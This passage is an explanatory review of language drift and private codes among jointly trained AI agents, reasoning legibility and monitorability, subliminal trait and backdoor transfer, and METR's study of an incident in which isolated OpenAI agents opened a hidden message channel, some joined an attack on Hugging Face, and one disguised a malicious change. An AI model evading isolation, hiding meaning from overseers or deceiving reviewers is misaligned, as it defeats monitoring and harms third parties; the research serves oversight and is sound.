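Jacob and colleagues vary the goals instead of the partners' habits. They add a second version of the two-button game with the payoffs reversed, so that the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each version has its own speaker, called an instructor, but both versions share one listener, called the executor. The listener sees only the phrase.

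Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the first and second speakers send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. In good English, θ₁ should be 1 and θ₂ should be 0, because the second speaker wants the listener to push blue for a triangle. As before, θ_E is the probability that the listener does what the phrase means. The average success rate over the two games is

J = ½ + (θ₁ − θ₂)(θ_E − ½)

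and, in the paper's units of time,

dθ₁/dt = ½(θ_E − ½)
dθ₂/dt = −½(θ_E − ½)
dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂)

If the two speakers start with the same habits, however bad, θ₁ − θ₂ is zero and training does not change the listener at first, because any habit the speakers share helps in one game exactly as much as it hurts in the other. The speakers have to change first, and the listener's English determines the direction. If θ_E is above one half, training raises θ₁ and lowers θ₂. θ₁ − θ₂ then becomes positive, which raises θ_E, and the higher θ_E separates the speakers further.

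To get the exact path, write e for θ_E − ½ and g for θ₁ − θ₂. The equations become dg/dt = e and de/dt = g/2, so the second derivative of e is e/2. Starting from g = 0, the solution is

θ_E(t) = ½ + (θ_E(0) − ½) cosh(t/√2)

where cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 (here e is the usual constant, 2.718), which starts at 1 and only grows. The speakers' starting value doesn't appear. The formula holds until one of the numbers reaches 0 or 1, and after that θ₁ stays above θ₂, so the listener keeps moving the same way. A listener that starts anywhere above one half therefore ends with English. This is the paper's Proposition 2.

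Take the listener at 0.6 and give both speakers the starting value of 0.3 that led to the reversed code in the single game:

| Time | First speaker | Second speaker | Listener | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The listener never dips below its starting value, as it did in the single game.

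The second game does not make the reversed code any less rewarding. If the listener reads both phrases backwards and both speakers adjust, the team still wins every round. What the second game changes is which starting points lead there, and the proof depends on the speakers starting alike. If they don't, the same equations show that English survives only when

(θ_E − ½) + (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 > 0

With the listener at 0.6, speakers that start at θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₂ = 0.6 give 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04, and the listener ends up reversed. A designer can avoid this by starting all the speakers from the same weights. Speakers that already know some English also avoid it, because θ₁ then starts above θ₂.

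### A strategy game with several sets of rules

Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, the strategy game with 500 fixed human orders. They created new versions of the game by changing how much damage each kind of unit does to the others, and therefore which units are worth building. Each version had its own speaker, copied from the same imitation-trained model, and one listener learned from three versions at once.

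Each version got 15,000 games under each kind of training, and 45,000 in a second round. The table shows win rates against scripted opponents, with results from the longer training in brackets. The letters are the researchers' labels for the altered rules.

| Rules | Imitation only | Trained on one version | Trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3% | 65.7% (86.9%) | 76.5% (90.6%) |
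| G | 11.6% | 73.0% (74.1%) | 75.7% (77.6%) |
| H | 26.2% | 82.2% (91.4%) | 79.4% (83.5%) |
| J | 14.6% | 87.2% (93.0%) | 91.2% (93.7%) |

With equal training per version, the shared listener won more often than the single-version listener in three of the four versions, but it had played three times as many games in total. For a developer with a fixed budget, it is fairer to compare the shared listener's first figure with the single-version listener's figure in brackets. In that comparison, the single-version listener won more often in every version except G, and by 10 to 12 points in two of them.

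The shared listener's advantage was that it followed orders more accurately. To measure drift, the researchers sampled orders to build a unit and recorded which unit the listener built. For each kind of unit ordered, they calculated how often the listener built something else, then added up these shares. The total was 2.98 for the listener trained on the original rules alone and 1.98, a third lower, for the one trained on three versions. Much mismatch remained, even though every order was a well-formed human sentence. The researchers give totals for these two listeners only, so some of the mismatch may date from the imitation stage.

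They also paired the listeners with speakers they had not trained with:

| Speaker | Rules | Listener trained on one version | Listener trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Original | 48.4% (59.2%) | 60.7% (67.2%) |
| Trained on D | D | 74.8% (85.9%) | 88.3% (89.1%) |
| Trained on E | E | 57.5% (68.7%) | 72.9% (76.6%) |
| Trained on F | F | 73.2% (83.8%) | 87.3% (92.3%) |

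Here the shared listener won more often even with the same total number of games, but by only 1.5 to 4 points. The first row comes closest to a test with people, since that speaker learned its orders only from people. The listeners were also using the orders. When a speaker chose orders at random under rules D, the shared listener won 33.2 per cent of its games, compared with 88.3 per cent with the speaker trained for those rules.

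Training on tasks with different rules probably helps because a misreading such as "spearman" for "swordman" is no longer rewarded in every task. Tasks that all reward the same misreading would not help. Designers should therefore choose tasks that need the same words for different purposes, and check for drift in words that every task uses in the same way.

### Groups that drift together

In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) argue that agents trained together in a fixed group gradually lose the differences that came from their random starting weights, and settle on the same arbitrary conventions. Swapping partners within such a group would not reveal the drift, since all the agents share the new meanings. Agents that begin as copies of one model, as Agarwal and colleagues' did, have even less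 variety at the start.

Gupta and colleagues instead build up a store of up to 200 past speakers and train a listener to adapt quickly to any of them. The newest speaker then trains with that listener, learns to imitate 5,000 human descriptions, and joins the store. The first speaker in the store has learned only from human descriptions, so while it remains there, the listener has to keep understanding something close to human language. Once the store is full, it keeps a random sample of past speakers, so the first may be removed. A designer could prevent this by exempting that speaker from removal.

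They report that their agents did better than agents trained with earlier methods, both with training partners and with people, in a game about photographs and one in which agents described English sentences in German. The agents also return to human descriptions in every cycle, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the growing group.

These experiments used small networks, with 2.8 million weights in each MiniRTS speaker and 2.4 million in the listener. Large language models start with far better English, which makes reversal less likely in the two-button equations, but they also have much more capacity to learn a separate dialect for each partner.

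## Large language models whose wording drifts under reinforcement learning

It is unclear whether a large language model's stronger English protects it from drift or its greater capacity makes drift easier. Very few researchers have trained two or more language models together on a task reward and then measured drift in their messages.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that training language-model agents to cooperate would reward them for sending only the distinctions their partners need. It cites Lee and colleagues' 2019 translation game as an example of agents that start with natural language and lose it. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists drift as a risk of fine-tuning on a task reward. It suggests adding a divergence penalty, freezing some layers, and using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

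### Language models trained as a team

The nearest equivalent of the small-network experiments comes from Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*. They trained one Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to play both agents in a conversation. In some tasks each agent held half of the documents needed to answer a question, and in others one agent solved a problem while its partner criticised the solution. For each question the program generated several conversations, scored them, and fine-tuned the model on the best. The score was

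R = R_task − λ_token R_token + λ_loss / R_loss

where R_token is the conversation's length relative to the longest attempt, and R_loss grows as the conversation becomes less probable under the original Llama model. The last term therefore rewards ordinary wording, much as Lee and colleagues' language-model term did.

On one set of split-document questions, an untrained pair that debated in plain English scored 25.9 out of 100, by word overlap with the right answer, and used 544 tokens (pieces of words) per question. The best trained pair scored 74.2 with 55 tokens. Chen, Yuan and colleagues then trained again without the language term:

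| Training method | Split documents, with term | Without | Science debate, with term | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best conversations | 72.4 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| Learning from better–worse pairs | 66.1 | 63.0 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Alternating the two | 74.2 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 76.3 |

Dropping the term lowered the score in all six comparisons, by 2.6 points on average, though the smallest gaps could be noise. One question asked which of two films came out more recently. With the term, each agent sent the name of the film it had read about and its release date. Without it, one agent sent "1968" and the other "2011", each with a guess at the answer. The agents still answered correctly because each knew which film its own date belonged to, but a person reading the exchange would have to work out which date went with which film.

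This result is encouraging but limited. The experiment selected good conversations instead of following a policy gradient. It also penalised length, so the language term may have helped mainly by stopping messages from becoming too short to be useful. The only evidence on readability is examples like the one about the films.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning in self-play. One model, with 4 to 8 billion weights, played every member of a team that had to choose the best option from a table of ratings. Each agent saw only some of the ratings. A program calculated how probable the correct option was, given what each agent knew, and rewarded a message for raising that probability. If a true report raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each listener's surprise falls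 by one bit and the message earns a reward of two bits.

The program uses a set of rules and a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B to extract the ratings claimed in each message. The frozen model acts as a kind of fixed listener. If a speaker started writing "good" for a poor rating, the extractor would record a false claim, which earns no positive reward for information even when the trained partner understands it. The table also grounds the words, as photographs did for Lee and colleagues. This probably discourages private meanings for ratings, although the researchers designed the reward to teach agents to share information. Their main measures are scores on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, where the method did best overall, and how often agents shared private evidence or ignored their teammates.

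In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran the best test with human readers. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model to describe one of four pictures repeatedly to a second model that did not learn. The speaker tried four descriptions of each picture, and training favoured the shortest successful one over the rest. When the speaker then played with people, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over a game with photographs, and people's success rose by about 15 per cent. Messages from a speaker trained on success alone became 7 per cent longer.

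So training against another model can make a speaker briefer while people still understand it. But the people in these games learned the shorthand as it developed, because they saw the right picture after every guess. Someone who joined at the twentieth message or read the exchange afterwards would have missed that history. The repeated social games are the only case described so far in which jointly trained language models lost language, and the cause was faulty updates.

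### Codes without any training

Language models can also stop writing readable English while their weights stay fixed. In *GlossoGen*, one agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien patient and another has the list of treatments, which changes each round. Every character they send uses up time. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds with GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with a limit of either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. Between rounds, the agents in half of the games could also discuss what had gone wrong, without a limit.

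With a tight budget and these discussions, average perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, rose to about 1,700, compared with 320 for agents with neither. The researchers describe the resulting languages as incomprehensible to people. Weaker models such as Qwen3-32B didn't invent codes under the same conditions, but they could learn an existing one by observing its use. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two different models with fixed weights also developed a shared code when only their prompts changed. The successful pairs used a place-value system, in which a symbol's meaning depends on its position, as a digit's does in a number.

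When agents agree on a code in discussion, a reader with the whole log can look up what the code means, but a convention that reinforcement learning has built into the weights during training leaves no record of its meaning.

### Reasoning that people struggle to read

Researchers know much more about a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself before it answers. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a program checks the final answer and the reasoning receives no reward.

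DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning in 2025, is an early example. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers reported "poor readability and language mixing", especially switches between English and Chinese. A reward for staying in one language made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance, though the developers called the loss slight. Sullivan and Koller point out that language mixing may not be drift, since bilingual people do it too.

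Jose (2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes write passages that look like nonsense in the middle of valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably lowered performance, so they matter, but it isn't clear whether they hold information in a private vocabulary or only give the network more steps in which to compute. Replacing them with passages of similar length from another problem would help to tell these apart, just as swapping an agent's messages tests its listener better than removing them.

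Other cases involve ordinary words used in unusual ways. In 2025, joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 habitually wrote "fudge" for "sabotage" in its reasoning. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found reasoning by GPT-5 that included the sentence "Ear illusions." Readers can work out the meaning of "fudge" from its repeated use in context, but there is no obvious way to work out what "Ear illusions" means.

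In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. It can fall because the model's wording has drifted, because the model writes less, or because it reaches its answer without using the reasoning it writes, so OpenAI's statement alone isn't evidence of drift.

### Drift as a distance

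Sullivan and Koller (2026) ask whether the reward alone can produce such changes. They treat a model π as a rule that gives every pair of reasoning z and answer y a probability for a question x, and define its language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions of Σ P(z, y | x) log [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where P is the probability that a person would write that reasoning and answer. This is a KL divergence, but it runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. It becomes large when the model gives very little probability to something people write. A model that always produced one perfect English solution would have infinite drift, because it would never write any of the others. The definition therefore resembles Lu and colleagues' test of how well a speaker predicts human sentences more than a test of whether its own sentences look human.

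Their first theorem is that training on final answers permits unlimited drift. They prove this by constructing a model that always gives the right answer, but only after writing the reasoning people are least likely to write. Mixing this model into the original in growing proportions increases the drift without limit and never lowers the reward.

Suppose people write readable reasoning 99 per cent of the time and gibberish 1 per cent, and that the starting model does the same and gets 40 per cent of answers right:

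| Share of the original model left | Readable reasoning | Right answers | Drift from the reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 94% | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 99.4% | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099% | 99.994% | 9.1 |

Mixing in a model that always answers correctly after readable reasoning would produce the same column of right answers. The two paths earn the same reward, as English and its reverse did in the two-button game. The theorem shows that gibberish is allowed, but not how often it would emerge in a real training run.

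The second theorem covers supervised fine-tuning. Training brings the model closer to its examples, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language, so the drift cannot exceed some finite number γ.

For any text, take the probability that people would produce it and divide by the probability that the examples' source would produce it. The proof's formula for γ multiplies the largest such ratio over all possible texts by the starting distance between the model and the examples. If the source makes each word of a 100-word solution half as probable as people would, the ratio for that solution is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The proof also assumes that lengths and vocabulary are finite and that no text has zero probability. It establishes a real difference between the two kinds of training, but its bound is far too loose to use as a safety limit.

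### Whether a cap on drift must cost reward

In the third and most pessimistic theorem, raising any cap on drift raises the best achievable reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't fully preserve readable reasoning without giving up performance.

The proof starts from the ideal model, which puts all its probability on the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the ideal model gives zero probability to some things people write, and its drift is infinite. Any model under a finite cap on drift therefore earns less reward than the ideal model. Mixing a little of the ideal model into the best capped model raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap. Otherwise the capped model would not have been the best.

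The argument is valid, but it does not show that the text becomes unreadable, because the drift it requires can come entirely from the answers. Sullivan and Koller recognise this and reply that such a change is still drift. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing human reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong reasoning, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to.

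There is another possibility. The model could write what the successful people write. If a fraction p of human solutions to a problem are right, the smallest drift that allows a model to succeed with probability a is

p log(p/a) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − a)]

and a model reaches this minimum by keeping all right human solutions in their original proportions while making the wrong ones rarer:

| Success rate wanted | Drift needed if 90% of human solutions are right | Drift needed if 1% are right |
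|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 6.8 |

In every row of the table, the model's correct solutions would be in ordinary human language. The table measures how much less often the model makes human mistakes. On the easier problem, with a cap of 0.37, the model would get one fewer answer right in a thousand. The theorem doesn't provide such figures, and Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steeply the reward falls as the cap tightens. They also haven't yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

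Their worry still applies to problems that nobody has solved. There may be no human solution for training to make more frequent, so the model has to find new reasoning. Whether it writes that reasoning in English depends on what training reinforces. A cap on LD would work poorly here because it would penalise a clear new proof as well as an unreadable one. It would be better to measure whether a reader can follow the text.

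### Thirty runs on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The models had previously learned only to predict text. For each model, five runs used reinforcement learning based on the final answer, and five used imitation of the dataset's written solutions.

To test legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from nothing to nine tenths of its length. Three other small models saw each fragment without the question and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, right or wrong. In a second test, the readers were models trained the same way as the writer but from a different random seed. Each score below is the area under the curve across the cut-off points for reinforcement, minus the same area for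 imitation. A negative score means that reinforcement made the reasoning harder to follow. The scores in brackets compare checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| After reinforcement | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 (−0.28) | −0.17 (−0.18) | +0.02 (+0.01) |
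| Legibility to sister runs | −0.17 (−0.15) | −0.09 (−0.14) | +0.56 (+0.39) |

Sullivan and Koller explain the split by how new the task was to each model. Before reinforcement learning, the models would answer a question and then go on to invent more questions. Qwen already had a right answer somewhere in 61 per cent of its outputs, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. On this account, Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and they picked up new ways of writing in the process. The Qwen result fits earlier work cited by Sullivan and Koller, which found that reinforcement learning tends to choose solutions close to the original model.

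The changes in the text are mild. In a problem about a dog whose grooming costs $100, a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the problem didn't involve buying a dog. In another problem it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The final answer was right both times. The sentence about the dog is a milder case of what happened with "punk" for "child", since a phrase has taken on a wrong meaning without lowering the score. Only a comparison with Llama's writing before training could show whether the reward caused this or a weak model was already making such errors.

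The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state the scale of the areas. If the horizontal axis ran from 0 to 0.9, an area as large as Qwen's 0.56 would be almost impossible, because readers can hardly guess an answer from the first half of a solution. The points are more likely to be one unit apart, which would make −0.24 an average gap of between two and three percentage points, concentrated in the later fragments.

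The measure also depends on whether the answers are correct, not just on how clear the wording is. Most of Llama's and Gemma's answers were wrong, and a reader who does the arithmetic correctly will fail to predict a wrong answer even if the English is plain. Comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy keeps the number of mistakes similar, but the mistakes may still be of different kinds.

The result for sister runs resembles what happens when partners are swapped between training runs. Sullivan and Koller take it as a sign that each reinforced run drifts in its own direction, which would mean that a sister model is a poor monitor. That may be right, but the reinforced Llama runs were also harder for outsiders to read, so their sisters may have struggled for the same reason. The readers' skill also matters. Qwen's reinforced runs read one another better than its imitators did, but they were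 also better at mathematics, and their lead in reading shrank when the researchers matched accuracy. Comparing how well each run predicts its own answers and its sisters' would show whether sisters struggle because each run has its own dialect or because the text is hard for any model to read.

Two checks support the assumption that the models used the reasoning they wrote. A model's confidence in its answer generally rose as it received more of its own reasoning. It fell, for every kind of model, when the researchers substituted reasoning of similar length from another problem. The main weakness is the small number of models. There were two on one side and one on the other, and novelty changed together with model family, so any other peculiarity of Qwen could explain the difference. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that all of this drift is much milder than the illegible passages in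 leading systems.

### What readability has cost in practice

The theorem about caps applies to the best possible model, but training may not find that model. Keeping a model's wording close to ordinary language can help training find a better one, as it probably did for Lee and colleagues' German score. This would also explain why Chen, Yuan and colleagues' scores fell when they removed the language term.

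DeepSeek's result with a penalty on language switching suggests the opposite, but the penalty targeted something narrower than legibility. A rule that reasoning must stay in one language forbids a switch into Chinese that a bilingual reader could follow, yet permits nonsense in English. The resulting drop in performance is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance would be lost by keeping reasoning legible.

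The favourable results come from question answering, short debates and picture games, where a pretrained model already had most of the skill. Under Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis, keeping the text readable should sacrifice little reward on these tasks, and more on tasks that a model can solve only by learning something new. No study in this group measured both legibility and reward on such a task at several strengths of constraint, so how much reward the most capable models would lose is unknown, and it can't be calculated from the theorem.

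### A private scratchpad and a message to a partner

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* infers that if reasoning inside one model drifts towards private codes, messages between agents face the same pressure. The formulas partly bear this out. The expected reward of a reasoning model is

J = Σ p(x) π(z | x) π(y | x, z) R(x, y)

which has the form of the speaker and listener's reward, with the reasoning z in place of the message. R leaves out the wording in both cases. The writer and reader of a scratchpad are also the same network, so training always changes them together. That is the arrangement in which private meanings form most easily, and a team of copies that trains on a shared reward is close to it.

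A model that rereads its own reasoning also has the question, as the x in the last factor shows, and the internal states it computed while writing, so its text can be a fragment that helps a calculation along. But a partner has only the words and whatever it already knows. If the agents hold different information, a message has to carry the missing part, and text that served only as extra computing time would be useless to the partner. This should keep messages more informative than scratchpads, though not closer to English, since the two trained clip-art agents also exchanged plenty of information that people couldn't read.

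Agents that write to people, other companies' models or ordinary software lose reward when those readers misunderstand, which helps protect their wording from drift. A scratchpad usually has no outside reader whose misunderstanding would reduce reward. A team trained only with copies of itself, on a reward that ignores wording, also lacks this protection, so its messages should be expected to behave more like a scratchpad. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, question whether agents should use words with each other at all.

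Chen, Lin and colleagues' rating game could directly test whether rewarding outcomes teaches agents something that their original English doesn't convey. They trained some teams by rewarding messages through a frozen reader and others on the final team outcome alone. The test would replace one agent in each team with an untrained copy of the model and compare how much each team's score falls.

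## Reading the messages that copies of one model exchange

A person who reads a log of messages between copies of one language model usually can't retrain the copies or replace one to see what happens, but may be able to find out how the developer trained them. The training history is useful because drift research supports different predictions for copies that never trained together, copies that trained as a team, and copies that started from one model and then trained apart.

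### What the training history predicts

Many systems run several instances of one finished model and divide the work among them. If the model's reward never depended on one instance understanding another, nothing has pushed writer and reader towards a private agreement, so the process in the two-button game shouldn't occur. But the copies share every habit the model acquired while training alone. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. The sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. A second copy has the same habit, so it is unlikely to treat the sentence as odd.

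Copies can also agree on a code while they talk, as the GlossoGen agents did. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues, who used prompts alone to compress text into a form that language models can read but people can't. So copies can write illegibly without joint training. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often outsiders misread the ordinary messages of such copies.

The risk of drift is highest for copies trained on a team reward, because every update changed the writer and the reader together. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from small networks. The language models that Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained mostly kept to readable shorthand, but the reward favoured ordinary wording, and nobody tested whether people could act on the messages.

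Copies trained separately have had no chance to develop a code together, so they are more likely to misunderstand each other than to use one. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* gives the example of an agent that tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If one agent counts any concern as high-risk and the other counts only severe ones, both believe they are enforcing the same policy. Differences in fine-tuning or system prompts can cause such a gap. Because the misunderstanding harms the agents' own work, someone who checks the results may find it. The evidence that separately trained copies grow apart comes mainly from Sullivan and Koller's small models, whose sister runs had trouble following one another in two of three model families.

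### Why a second copy is a poor witness

Asking a second copy of the model what a puzzling message means is more like asking the first copy again than getting an independent opinion, because two copies with the same weights and the same prompt compute the same probabilities for every word.

An invented example shows how little their agreement is worth. Suppose a model reads one phrase in ten differently from people. When its reading matches human usage, a second copy agrees with the first 95 per cent of the time. When the reading is private, the second copy still agrees 90 per cent of the time. After the two copies have agreed, the probability that the reading is private is

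0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

which is barely below the original 0.10. Ten agreeing copies would bring it down only to about 0.06, even if their remaining errors were independent. Now suppose an outside reader accepts 90 per cent of the ordinary readings and 10 per cent of the private ones. Agreement from this one reader lowers the probability to about 0.012. The same weakness affects any group that has drifted together, where swapping partners doesn't reveal the drift either.

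A copy's explanation can also differ from its behavior. If someone had asked the drifted translators to define "punk", they might have given the dictionary meaning, even though the listener wrote "Kind" whenever it read the word. A copy's explanation is still a useful first guess, particularly for jargon, and a reader can check it against other uses of the word.

### What outsiders could read in July 2026

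In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a place to leave each other messages. Within a few days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could make out.

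It isn't clear how these agents were trained. About 95 per cent were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate that training.

The messages consist mostly of English words and technical terms. They look odd largely because the agents had to write them as directory names, which limited their length and ran the words together. The first one was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. In it, the agent named its task, said that no other part of a program used a certain output, and asked for ideas. METR believes that agents put "zz" at the front to make the messages appear first, because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

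METR used search patterns to sort about 93 per cent of the entries by type, so the general purpose of most messages was clear. It counted some 37,600 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,300 that asked a question or made a request. But the patterns could only identify questions, not establish what they meant. The great majority of entries were fragments of encoded files. METR identified 5,855 files, decoded 4,489 and inspected only a small part of the decoded ones. Much of what the agents told each other may therefore have gone unread for reasons unrelated to drift.

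The investigators found individual messages and pieces of reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. When they paraphrase the agents' reasoning, they mark the parts they weren't sure of, sometimes with just the word "unknown". They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a group project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Early on, they also couldn't tell whether a name always belonged to the same agent. A fuller set of transcripts settled this by letting them trace virtually any message to its writer.

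The agents had also given ordinary words special meanings. A "poisoned" agent had seen an answer in a way that it thought would disqualify it. A "causal" scorer checked how an agent had obtained its answer. METR believes that in one message "oracle" meant the information that an experiment would produce. The transcripts helped readers work out these meanings because the agents used the words while reasoning about their plans.

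The agents seemed to have less trouble. METR often saw them apparently understand messages immediately, even when the messages seemed to contain too little context. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar tasks. This fits the idea that copies of a model read messages in the same way, but similar tasks alone could explain it. A better test would be to give a model from another developer the same task and messages and see whether it responds as quickly.

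Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR's investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about one in twenty of the agents they were studying. These readers produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and METR found that they often uncritically adopted the view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent attached an innocent description to a malicious change, and the reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, also GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw neither reader plainly lie, but it could not rule out deception in the analysis.

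This isn't proof that models favour their own copies, because METR didn't report a comparison with another developer's model, and a language model may take on the viewpoint of anything it summarises. The investigation didn't measure drift either, since that would require knowing how well people understood the same agents before training, or how well the agents did with reworded messages. The words in the log were mostly readable, but their meaning depended on context that the reader had to rebuild using a model related to the one that wrote them.

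### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Training on a log can also change a model in ways that reading the log would not reveal. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's text that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tunes on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

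The effect extends beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered general instructions unrelated to counting. A student copy trained on these answers got better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts stayed at that model's accuracy of 26.6 per cent, so the improvement did not come merely from extra training on such answers. The paper also reports that backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, can pass from teacher to student.

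Teacher and student generally need to start from the same model. A student built on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5 per cent on letter counting after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3 for its control and 9.8 for the untrained Nemotron. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with a different base, in both directions. The table shows how often each model named the animal that the teacher favoured:

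| Animal | Qwen before | Qwen after an OLMo teacher | OLMo before | OLMo after a Qwen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Only the figure for dogs in the last column rose by more than a fraction of a point. With 5,000 answers on each side, that rise is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence because it is the largest of six comparisons.

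A simplified calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Let the teacher's weights be w + d, where w are the shared starting weights and d is the change that gave the teacher its trait. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jd, where J is the table of slopes that tells how each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at w and imitates these outputs under squared error takes a first step of

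u = ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is u · d = η|Jd|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it where it was. A student with a different base has different slopes, so nothing guarantees that its step has anything to do with the trait.

A teacher that only received an instruction has no weight change d. Researchers have found that the instruction instead acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Masking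 these tokens in training removed most of the effect.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect with the original code, but its strength depended on the trait, the task and the model. It was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation. If that is right, training all of a model's weights might carry less risk. The paper leaves the OpenAI models out of its analysis because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

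Predicting which traits will pass is also hard. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8 per cent of the variation in how students ranked on acquiring that preference, but only 12.2 to 43.8 per cent when the students were sister models pretrained with a different random seed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on the output of a teacher with one favourite colour also raised the student's preference for similar colours, sometimes more than for the favourite itself. Testing a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss other traits it learned.

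Subliminal learning differs from language drift in both cause and effect. Drift changes what a message means to the agent that reads it, and it develops because a reward favours agents that understand each other. In subliminal learning, nobody rewards the teacher for being understood, and the student doesn't decode a message in the teacher's numbers. Training on the numbers adjusts the student's weights, and the teacher's trait appears when someone asks the student about something else. A copy that only reads the numbers, with its weights fixed, doesn't learn the trait in this way.

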